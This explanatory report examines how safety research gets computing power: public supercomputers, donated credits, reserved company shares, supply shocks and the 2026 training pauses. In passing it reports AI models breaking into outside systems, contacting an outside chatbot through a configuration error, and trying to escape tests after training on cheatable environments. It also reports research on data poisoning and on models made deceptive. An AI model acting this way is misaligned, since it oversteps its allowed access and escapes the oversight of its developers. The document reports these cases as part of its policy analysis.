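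The GPU in a GH200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and the government advertised Isambard-AI as having 5,444 H100s in *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The machine therefore has about 5,450 H100e. OpenAI had roughly 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 320 times as many, and could in theory have done a year of Isambard-AI's work in 27 hours. Anthropic's safety work alone used about nine times Isambard-AI's compute, based on a rough estimate of 48,000 H100e derived from Anthropic's published share.

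The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. If an H100 performs 1,979 trillion per second, 21 exaFLOPS would be about 10,600 H100s, almost twice as many as Isambard-AI contains. The government probably used the higher peak speed Nvidia quotes for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. If so, the 2030 goal is about 106,000 H100e, or 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

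Twentyfold growth in five years is 82% a year. If the world's stock of AI compute only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and AIRR's share of it would shrink by more than a third. British researchers would still have 20 times as much compute, which matters more to most of them than the comparison with OpenAI.

### What the 2026 evaluation found

In November 2026 the British government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that the consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, but this is self-reported, and users presumably want to keep a service they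 get for free.

The consultants found that capacity was sufficient to meet demand in the period they studied, though they saw signs that it was becoming a constraint. By contrast, the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Olson adds that applicants have sometimes asked for ten times the available computing time. Both accounts may be right. A call offers a fixed number of hours, so it can be oversubscribed while the machine still has idle time. The university was also writing a year after the launch, when use had grown. It wants money for a larger machine, which gives it a reason to stress demand. None of these accounts gives the total hours requested and awarded, which would settle the matter.

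A separate demand forecast by the consultancy Technopolis is hard to believe. According to Salmon, it puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. Those facilities would therefore have to supply at least 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The absolute figures are not useful, but the forecast that demand will grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031 may still be useful if the same error affects both the current and 2031 figures.

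AIRR has supported some safety research that academics could rarely afford. Geodesic Research, working with the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models from scratch on texts that portrayed AI positively or negatively. The University of Bristol reports that the negative texts made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, and that the positive texts had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. In another project, the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden vulnerability in models of very different sizes. Both projects needed control of a model's original training, so paying for access to a finished model would not have been enough.

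The consultants' £265,000 contract, listed on the government's Contracts Finder (2025), required them to assess objectives that included safer AI. Salmon describes findings on innovation, skills and partnerships, but none on safety.

### America's broker and California's plan

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with machines, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies provide. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the agency is making it permanent.

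NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners since NAIRR's launch. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900, across all 50 states. NSF's announcement gives no total for chips, hours or rejected requests, so NAIRR's capacity can't be compared with Isambard-AI's. Applicants generally have to work at an American university, nonprofit or public body, though some small companies with federal grants also qualify. The programme's goals include research on the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI.

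In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre for NAIRR. A federal task force had proposed in 2023 a NAIRR costing $2.6 billion over its first six years. The award will pay for a national portal, training and user support, but not chips, because the terms of the competition excluded "infrastructure acquisition", according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore has a permanent operations centre but still depends on other organisations for its compute.

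California has gone less far. Its frontier AI law of September 2025, Senate Bill 53, set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI, preferably within the University of California. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027, and even this work depends on the legislature funding it. The law provided no money for chips and left the rules on who may use the cluster to the plan.

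### Public compute in a shortage

A supercomputer that a government owns keeps running when rental prices rise, and no cloud company can take back its chips to serve a more profitable customer. But researchers who can no longer afford to rent will presumably apply for time on public machines instead, making awards harder to win and queues longer.

Some users of a public machine also have priority over others. The British government has promised guaranteed compute to the AI Security Institute and to Sovereign AI, its fund for start-ups. Through the fund, the start-up Prima Mente received a million GPU-hours to work on dementia, equal to 100 full Gateway awards or 2% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. UKRI says that the hours available at each fortnightly round depend on existing awards and overall use, so as guarantees grow, fewer hours are left for open applications. The AI Security Institute's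 guarantee helps government evaluators of AI systems but may leave academic safety researchers with less compute.

A government has to buy new computers in the same market as everyone else. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned in July 2025 that most of Britain's public research systems would reach end of life within 18 months, so their replacements were due during the shortage of 2026. A South Korean public supercomputer was delayed until 2026 because worldwide demand made AI chips hard to get, according to a local newspaper report cited in Wccftech's *South Korea’s “AI Supercomputer” Delayed To 2026*.

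Renting compute doesn't avoid this problem. Britain plans to expand AIRR partly with cloud capacity, and in July 2026 the government added a cloud access call to *AI Research Resource* (2026), its official page for the programme. Cloud capacity can be available much sooner than a new data centre, but the government has to renew the contract at whatever the market price is by then.

### Donated compute

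Donors usually give credits for a cloud service or an AI model, and occasionally free time on a cluster. The NAIRR pilot relied heavily on such gifts. At its launch, Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and other support, Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Epoch AI spends $20,000 to run its Erdős problems on one model, so a million dollars would pay for 50 evaluations of that kind.

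Individual awards can be much smaller. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of credits, which must be spent within a year. At the prices assumed in the earlier example, this buys about ten agent runs of 100 steps, or just over 80 with caching. That is enough runs to try out an idea but too few to measure a rare behaviour.

Credits normally work only on the donor's own service and under its terms of use. The donor also chooses which topics or people to support, and can close the programme once the current awards expire without breaking any commitment. Still, researchers who study closed models may have no alternative to credits.

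In a shortage, a donor gives up what a customer would have paid for each donated hour, so donating compute becomes more expensive when researchers need it most. Credits in dollars also buy fewer hours as prices rise. A donor can protect researchers from this by promising a number of hours on a named type of chip until a fixed date.

Governments and charities can distribute donated compute so that the donor doesn't choose which research it supports. For example, the UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems controllable. Amazon supplies cloud credits, but the programme selects the research. According to the institute, the project started in July 2025 with resources that included up to £5 million of these credits, and by February 2026 it had raised £27 million in total and chosen its first grantees.

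The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has lent researchers time on a cluster dedicated to AI safety. Its early documentation describes 32 servers rented from Oracle, with 256 Nvidia A100s in total. By Epoch AI's method, that is about 80 H100e, or 1.5% of Isambard-AI. But safety researchers don't have to compete there with projects on cancer or weather, and the people who judge their applications know the field. The rental guarantees access only until the contract ends. An order for 256 chips would then fall well short of the 1,000-chip minimum that Microsoft reportedly set for its newer chips in 2026, so the nonprofit might have to find another seller or buy its own machines.

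### A fixed share inside a company

Inside an AI company, reserving compute means promising the safety team a share that managers can't give to anyone else. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many colleagues, asked large technology companies and public funders to go much further than any company has, by putting at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. The aim was to make this spending comparable to spending on capabilities. The article noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

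A third of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 would have been worth about $2.7 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8 billion for the total. To reach a third, Anthropic would have to increase its reported share of about 6% more than fivefold. But the proposal concerns budgets, which also cover salaries, so a company could reach a third by hiring many safety researchers and still give them very few chips.

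A budget share also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of compute. If the price of compute doubles and the budget stays the same, a safety team with a third of the budget gets half as many hours as before. Other teams in the company also lose half their hours, so the safety team is still better off than it would be with only leftover compute.

Nobody has shown that a third is the right share. Bengio and his colleagues didn't derive that figure from a list of experiments, and ptd didn't derive the later proposal of a quarter that way either.

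### What an enforceable pledge has to state

OpenAI's 2023 pledge had no schedule and no method of measurement, so its safety team could not show that a delivery had been missed. A pledge that a team can enforce has to define the amount in a way that works in both growth and shortage. The table tests four rules for setting the amount, using the hypothetical company from the earlier model. The company starts with 100 units of compute, of which 75 are committed and 5 go to safety research. In the shortage, total compute falls to 85 and commitments stay at 75. In the boom, total compute doubles to 200 and commitments rise to 185.

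| Rule for safety research | At the start | Shortage | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of what the commitments leave | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A fixed 5 units | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% of all compute | 5 | 4.25 | 10 |
| 5% of all compute, but never less than 5 units | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The last rule protects safety research best, but it leaves other teams with less compute. Under it, exploratory research and new products together drop from 20 units to 5 in the shortage, a cut of 75% instead of 60%. Managers who sign such a pledge should expect those teams to object, and should decide in advance who will bear the loss.

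GPU-hours are a poor unit for the pledge, since a company can deliver them on its worst chips. An A100's peak 8-bit speed is about an eighth of a GB200's. Counting in H100e-hours corrects for speed, but a hundred old chips can't always replace ten new ones, because they have less memory and slower connections between them. Experiments on a frontier model may also need thousands of chips at once, which scattered idle hours can't provide. The pledge should therefore include some compute on the newest generation of chips and in large continuous blocks.

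The company also has to specify which compute the percentage applies to. Total compute is harder to manipulate than "R&D compute", which shrinks if managers reclassify a project as product development. Whichever the company chooses, it should recalculate the reserved amount every quarter. It also has to define safety research and say whether testing before a release counts.

A pledge using these terms might read as follows. Each quarter, the company will give 5% of its total H100e-hours to safety research that no release depends on, and never fewer hours than in the first quarter of the pledge. Half of those hours will be on its newest chips. If it falls short, it will make up the difference in the next quarter before it starts another large training run. An outside auditor will check the job logs and publish the result.

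The auditor and the penalty matter most in a shortage, when managers have the strongest reason to break the pledge. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs of every job would give an auditor the data, and evaluators who already work inside a company could do some of the checking. But a company can usually change a pledge it wrote itself. A legal requirement or a contract with an outside body would bind it more firmly, though no large developer is known to have accepted either for safety compute. Until one does, an internal share is probably the easiest kind of reserved compute to lose, but it is also the only kind that comes with access to the company's unreleased models.

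### Cost, delay and idle chips

Public machines are expensive, but owning one can cost less than renting if it is heavily used. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $300 million. If it runs at 90% of capacity for five years, it will supply about 215 million GPU-hours at $1.40 each, which is less than a one-year H100 contract cost even before the shortage. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, renting would have been cheaper only if the machine stood idle almost half the time. The public machine's true cost per hour is higher if the £225 million leaves out some of the electricity and staff.

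Two studies commissioned by government bodies also find large economic returns. Salmon reports a central estimate of £6 for every pound of public spending on AI compute. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) puts the benefit of an older general-purpose machine at £8.30 per pound. Neither figure measures the value of an hour of safety research.

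Slow procurement is a stronger objection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million in January 2026 to multiply Cambridge's AIRR capacity by six as early as that spring. UKRI added Zenith, apparently the machine this money bought, to the Gateway route only in mid-October, when it removed Dawn. Public machines also age quickly. In a year, Isambard-AI slipped from 11th to 15th in the world rankings, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Annual spending, which the British roadmap proposes, would help by avoiding long gaps between large purchases. Older chips are still good enough for most experiments on small models.

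Free compute attracts more requests than a machine can meet, and a fee would discourage people from asking for hours they barely need. But Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, told Olson that some socially valuable projects would be displaced if users were charged. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of the machine's users said they couldn't have done their work without free access. These users have an interest in keeping access free, but their answer is consistent with the 2024 survey, in which most academics had no cloud budget.

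Leaving chips idle would be a serious failing in a shortage, when other people need them. Isambard-AI clearly doesn't have this problem, but a safety team with a guaranteed block of chips might, because it may need thousands one week and few the next. The company can lend the unused chips to other teams if their jobs save their progress regularly and stop when the safety team wants the chips back. The company then loses little by keeping the reservation, but the arrangement only works for the safety team if managers do stop the other jobs, even a training run that is behind schedule.

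## What a deeper supply shock would do to priorities

The world has never lost a large part of its AI compute. In 2023 and 2026, buyers couldn't get all the chips they wanted, but the number of chips in use kept growing fast. Predictions of how a deeper shock would affect safety research therefore have to rely on a model and partial precedents. The closest precedents are the training pauses of 2026 and the shortages of helium, a gas that many university laboratories need.

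### Deliveries stop, or capacity falls

A supply shock can either stop deliveries of new chips while installed chips keep running, or reduce usable capacity, for example if data centres lose power or a cloud company takes back chips it has rented out.

A conflict over Taiwan could stop chip deliveries. The island makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC earns 70% of all revenue from making chips for other companies, and its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

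The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the chips added that year had twice the capacity of the existing stock. If deliveries had been 62% lower, the stock would still have grown by about three-quarters. Even if deliveries had stopped completely at the end of 2025, running capacity could have grown by another 25% to 67%, because only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by then were probably running.

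A halt in deliveries can reduce the compute available for research even though companies keep the chips they have, because they sign contracts with customers on the assumption that more chips are coming. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and has committed 50 to customers, which leaves 50 for all other uses, including research. That remainder falls to 25 if the company loses 25 units, but it also falls to 25 if the company loses nothing and its customer commitments grow to 75.

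The company in the earlier model had committed 45 units to customers and 30 to flagship training, which left 25. If its customer commitments tripled every year while its stock stayed the same, they would use up those 25 units in under five months. A real company would probably have longer, because managers can refuse new contracts and better software lets the same chips serve more requests.

The largest developers would also try to rent chips that other people were using. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps a fifth of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled it within a year while the world's stock stayed fixed, they would hold 80%, and everyone else would lose three-quarters of their compute. Existing contracts would prevent this from happening so quickly, and Google and Meta wouldn't give up their own chips. But academics and small evaluators would be among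 the first affected because they have the least protection.

### When the remainder runs out

The model gives a harsher result if usable capacity falls. With 75 of 100 units committed, a 10% loss of total compute cuts the remainder from 25 units to 15, so safety research and all other uses that draw on the remainder lose 40% of their compute. A 25% loss of total compute leaves them with none.

After a bigger loss, the company can't meet its commitments either. If it loses 40%, it has 60 units left for customers and flagship training, to which it has committed 75. The company could run the training at half speed on 15 units, break some of its contracts or suspend the training.

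Suspending training changes how many chips safety research gets. The table compares safety research's allocation when training keeps its claim on chips and when training stops. In the second case, the residual uses share the freed chips in the usual proportions, with a fifth going to safety research.

| Loss of compute | Compute left | Safety research if training keeps its claim | Safety research if training stops |
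|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 90 | 3 | 9 |
| 25% | 75 | 0 | 6 |
| 40% | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| 55% | 45 | 0 | 0 |

If the training run stops, safety research ends up with more than its original 5 units unless the company has lost at least 30% of its compute. This assumes that customers take none of the 30 units freed by stopping the run. If they take all 30, safety research gets no more than it would have if the run had continued. If they take half, safety research gets 3 units after the company loses 25% of its compute.

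OpenAI faced a mild version of this choice in September 2026, when heavy use of its new Astra model strained its capacity. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In the same period, Altman was discussing a possible slowdown in development with his staff. With new customers waiting, OpenAI would have had an immediate use for any chips freed by a training pause.

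### What each group would lose

Open-ended safety research inside a company would suffer the cuts in the table, while the testing and safeguards that a release depends on would keep their compute longer. Monitoring would also keep its compute if the company refused to run models unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it checks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as an additional 20% burden on aspects of training, which could be more compute because training involves more than inference.

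If half of the 30 units for flagship training go to inference, monitoring that inference takes another 3 units. After a 10% loss, the remainder would be 12 units instead of 15, and open-ended safety research would get 2.4 instead of 3. The company would use more compute for safety overall, but less for research into why models misbehave.

Academics who own their machines are the best protected, though they couldn't replace broken chips. If 5% of a cluster's GPUs failed each year, about 86 out of 100 would still work after three years. If nobody else could buy new chips, industry's lead over universities would grow more slowly. But colleagues who used to rent computing power would join the queue for these machines, as they would for public supercomputers.

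Academics who rent could lose out in both kinds of shock. If the price doubled from its March 2026 level to $4.70 an hour, a $100,000 grant would buy about 21,300 GPU-hours instead of 42,600. They would probably struggle to find a seller even at that price, since cloud companies were already turning away small buyers when the world's stock of chips was growing. Researchers who rent by the hour have no contract that entitles them to chips the following week.

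Evaluators who rely on donated credits have even less protection, because donors can stop giving when paying customers want the chips. Evaluators are in a much stronger position when a developer needs their tests before a release. But if flagship training stopped, developers would release fewer models and need those tests less often. Evaluators who study open models on their own chips could continue their work.

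### How scarcity could help safety research

A severe shortage might still be good for safety research, mainly because it could stop the training of more capable AI systems. In the model, flagship training uses 30 units of compute and safety research uses 5, so each week without training would free enough compute for six weeks of safety research. A six-week pause would free enough for 36 weeks. A pause would also free the engineers who run the training, many of whom have the skills to run large safety experiments.

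Researchers would also have more time to study each model before a stronger one replaced it. If the next model came a year later, outside evaluators could repeat their tests often enough to measure rare behaviour. Interpretability researchers could finish explaining part of a model before it became obsolete, and the developer could fix the faults they found.

Small-scale work, such as Anthropic's $1,200 alignment projects, could continue inside companies and on universities' own machines. If capabilities research depends more on compute than safety research does, a shortage would slow capabilities research more and give safety researchers time to catch up.

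But a halt in deliveries wouldn't stop capabilities research. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. They would have a strong reason to look for more efficient training methods, which would let them build more capable models once deliveries resumed.

The extra time might also be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to pause their research to gain time, but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a shortage of a few months would help with particular faults but wouldn't give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence.

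Governments could decide where the freed chips go. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, has proposed a way to do this if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. The proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow automated AI development. Under the proposal, analysts would identify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that research.

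The company could use the freed chips to make AI research safer, to help society withstand the effects of AI, or to serve customers and build new applications. Only the first necessarily provides compute for safety research. A company could follow the proposal by using every freed chip to serve customers, which in the model leaves safety research no better off. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also asks that any policy slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and if possible speed it up. In a severe shortage, that condition would favour customers.

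The proposal was designed for dangerous research rather than a chip shortage, and Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. The proposal would also require a way to check how companies use their chips. The think tank recommends developing that technology now, including test hardware that nonprofits could use.

Whether scarcity helps or harms safety research inside a company depends mostly on whether the flagship training run stops. If chip deliveries halt, the company has little reason to end a run that already has its chips, so safety research loses compute as new customers arrive. If a deeper loss stops the run, safety research can gain compute, but only if managers keep the freed chips away from customers. That means turning down revenue when customers want more compute than the company has. Managers would be more likely to do that if a legal rule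 required it or if they had already reserved compute for safety research.

The company also needs enough revenue through the shock to keep paying its researchers. If it loses so much capacity that it has to break contracts with its main customers, it may cut staff as well as compute, and the safety team could shrink even though flagship training has stopped.

### What the training pauses of 2026 moved

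OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. The pauses offer a rare chance to see whether compute moves to safety research when training stops, although they were not supply shocks, since neither company had lost any chips.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company barred its most capable models from any job in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

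Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI's own account gives some support for this. Each research job had to move to a more secure environment before it could resume, and secure capacity was scarce. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first. But the same account suggests that the pause had interrupted some safety research, since these jobs had to move too.

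OpenAI gave no figure for the compute it transferred to safety research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes safeguards that the company strengthened during the delay but doesn't mention how it used the idle chips. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. This fits the model, in which the flagship run takes priority over other experiments, though OpenAI may have had security reasons to restart it first.

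OpenAI paused again in September after a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this pause covered evaluation as well as training and put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that stops running its most capable models because they may escape also stops many of the experiments its safety researchers want to run. A chip shortage wouldn't create that problem, so the OpenAI pauses may understate how much safety research could gain from a shortage.

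The pauses had a more lasting effect on monitoring. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring its most capable models in most settings, including every internal use that involved tools. The company also required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development.

The best-documented changes at Anthropic concern staff rather than a stated amount of compute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic started this effort in early April, before it disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, so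 the effort was not a response to those incidents.

Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks in which models learn, for about a month in April. Staff checked the environments and found problems in more than 10% of them. In a related experiment, researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that let it cheat. In simulations, the model was then willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. A pause could free chips for compute-heavy safety research like this, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the experiment used chips freed by the freeze or a later pause.

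After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also paused all outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. The independent evaluators who ran those tests lost access during a pause meant to improve safety, and resumed only under stricter rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted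 the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay. Some of the chips meant for pretraining may therefore have gone to other capabilities research, and none of these accounts gives the number that went to safety.

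Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that outsiders can't check the delay because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since the company also told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would be a legal risk. It adds that new Claude models kept going on sale during the delay. This also fits the model, because Anthropic delayed future training without cutting back what it sold.

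Amodei announced one rule that gives safety researchers a clear advantage. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, safety, alignment and security researchers can use it, but Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule reserves access to the model and does not set aside any amount of compute. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

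The pauses moved staff to safety and security, and for a time gave safety jobs priority at OpenAI. People who argue that halting training frees compute for safety research can cite the staff moves, but there is no published figure for how many chips, if any, were reassigned.

### How helium suppliers treated university laboratories

The helium market shows how suppliers treat small scientific customers when a vital input runs short. Hospitals use liquid helium to cool the magnets in MRI scanners, and chemists and biologists use it in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machines, which reveal the structure of molecules. The world has had at least five helium shortages since 2006.

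During the 2018–20 shortage, the market consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated that the world was about 10% short of helium, but some researchers lost a larger share of their supply, according to Physics Today's *Helium users are at the mercy of suppliers*. The model predicts this pattern for users with a weak claim, but Kornbluth's explanation was that the shortage had hit some suppliers harder than others, so a laboratory's loss depended on its supplier.

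Evidence from 2022 shows more directly how helium suppliers ranked their customers. UC Davis' *New Helium Allocation to Campus* reports that Airgas cut the University of California's campuses to 65% of the previous year's use but gave its medical accounts 100%, while Linde cut both to 50%. Airgas protected the users it considered more important, as the model assumes. In a chip shortage, a cloud company could do the same or, like Linde, cut all its customers by the same percentage.

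Kornbluth told Marketplace that suppliers gave priority to medical uses and critical infrastructure, and that customers they viewed as less critical could get even less. According to Marketplace's *With helium in short supply, scientists are worried* (2022), even the US National Weather Service, a government agency, launched fewer weather balloons to save helium.

A helium contract helped buyers but did not guarantee delivery. Four of the five major suppliers declared force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from delivering when events beyond its control prevent it, according to Physics Today's *Helium is again in short supply* (2022). They supplied only 45% to 60% of the agreed amounts. Buyers without contracts had the most trouble, and the price they paid had doubled within months. Eva Andrei, a physicist at Rutgers University, could run only one or two of her four microscopes. A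 supplier had earlier offered her a contract on the condition that she not recycle helium.

Even a large institution like the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had to deactivate two of its 24 NMR machines when its monthly allocation fell 61%, from 2,400 litres to 940. It expected to fit all its researchers onto the remaining machines, though some might have to work late on a Saturday night.

Laboratories that could recycle their helium coped much better. Northwestern University received only 45% of the helium it usually bought, but it recovered about 70% of the gas it used and had built up a stock of about 5,000 litres. Harvard's recovery plant served 12 laboratories at reduced prices, but the university still had to buy helium because some gas always escaped, according to Harvard Gazette's *Helium shortage 4.0 makes its way to Harvard* (2022). Similarly, a university that owns its GPUs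 can keep working through a shortage but eventually needs replacements.

In 2026 the war in the Middle East cut off exports from Qatar, which had supplied about 30% of the world's helium. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) reports that chipmakers and medical imaging had priority for the remaining helium, while researchers ranked lower, alongside sellers of party balloons. Many laboratories were still coping in April thanks to recycling, stocks and long-term contracts. But Linde told an imaging centre at Massachusetts General Hospital that it could supply no liquid helium for the time being, and a facility in Connecticut found a new supplier at twice the price.

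Shared equipment became more important as individual laboratories ran short of helium. In Japan, facilities that couldn't recycle their helium shut down instruments, and research became concentrated at shared centres such as one at the University of Osaka. The University of Colorado set up a forum to divide its allocation between campuses and track orders, and its staff met the supplier regularly to ask for more. Universities could share GPUs and bargain for them in the same way, but their researchers would probably have to move to large shared machines and accept longer queues.

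Governments did little to help. The US government planned to sell its helium reserve in 2022, and a bill in Congress would have required the buyer to keep supplying federally funded researchers. Physics Today reported that the bill was unlikely to advance unless Congress attached it to more popular legislation. Safety researchers who expect a government to direct chips to them in an emergency would need stronger political support than helium users had, or an arrangement already in place.

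Unlike helium suppliers, who don't compete with university chemists, AI developers and many cloud companies want chips for their own models, so they have a further reason to leave outside researchers short. But a GPU can be reused after an experiment, and a researcher can usually save a job and resume it later, whereas an NMR magnet that runs out of helium may be permanently damaged.

However, some lost research can't be repeated. Sandra Yuter, an atmospheric scientist, told Marketplace that when the weather service skips a balloon launch, nobody can collect the data later. An evaluator who can't get compute before a model's release may be able to test the model later, but by then people will already be using it.
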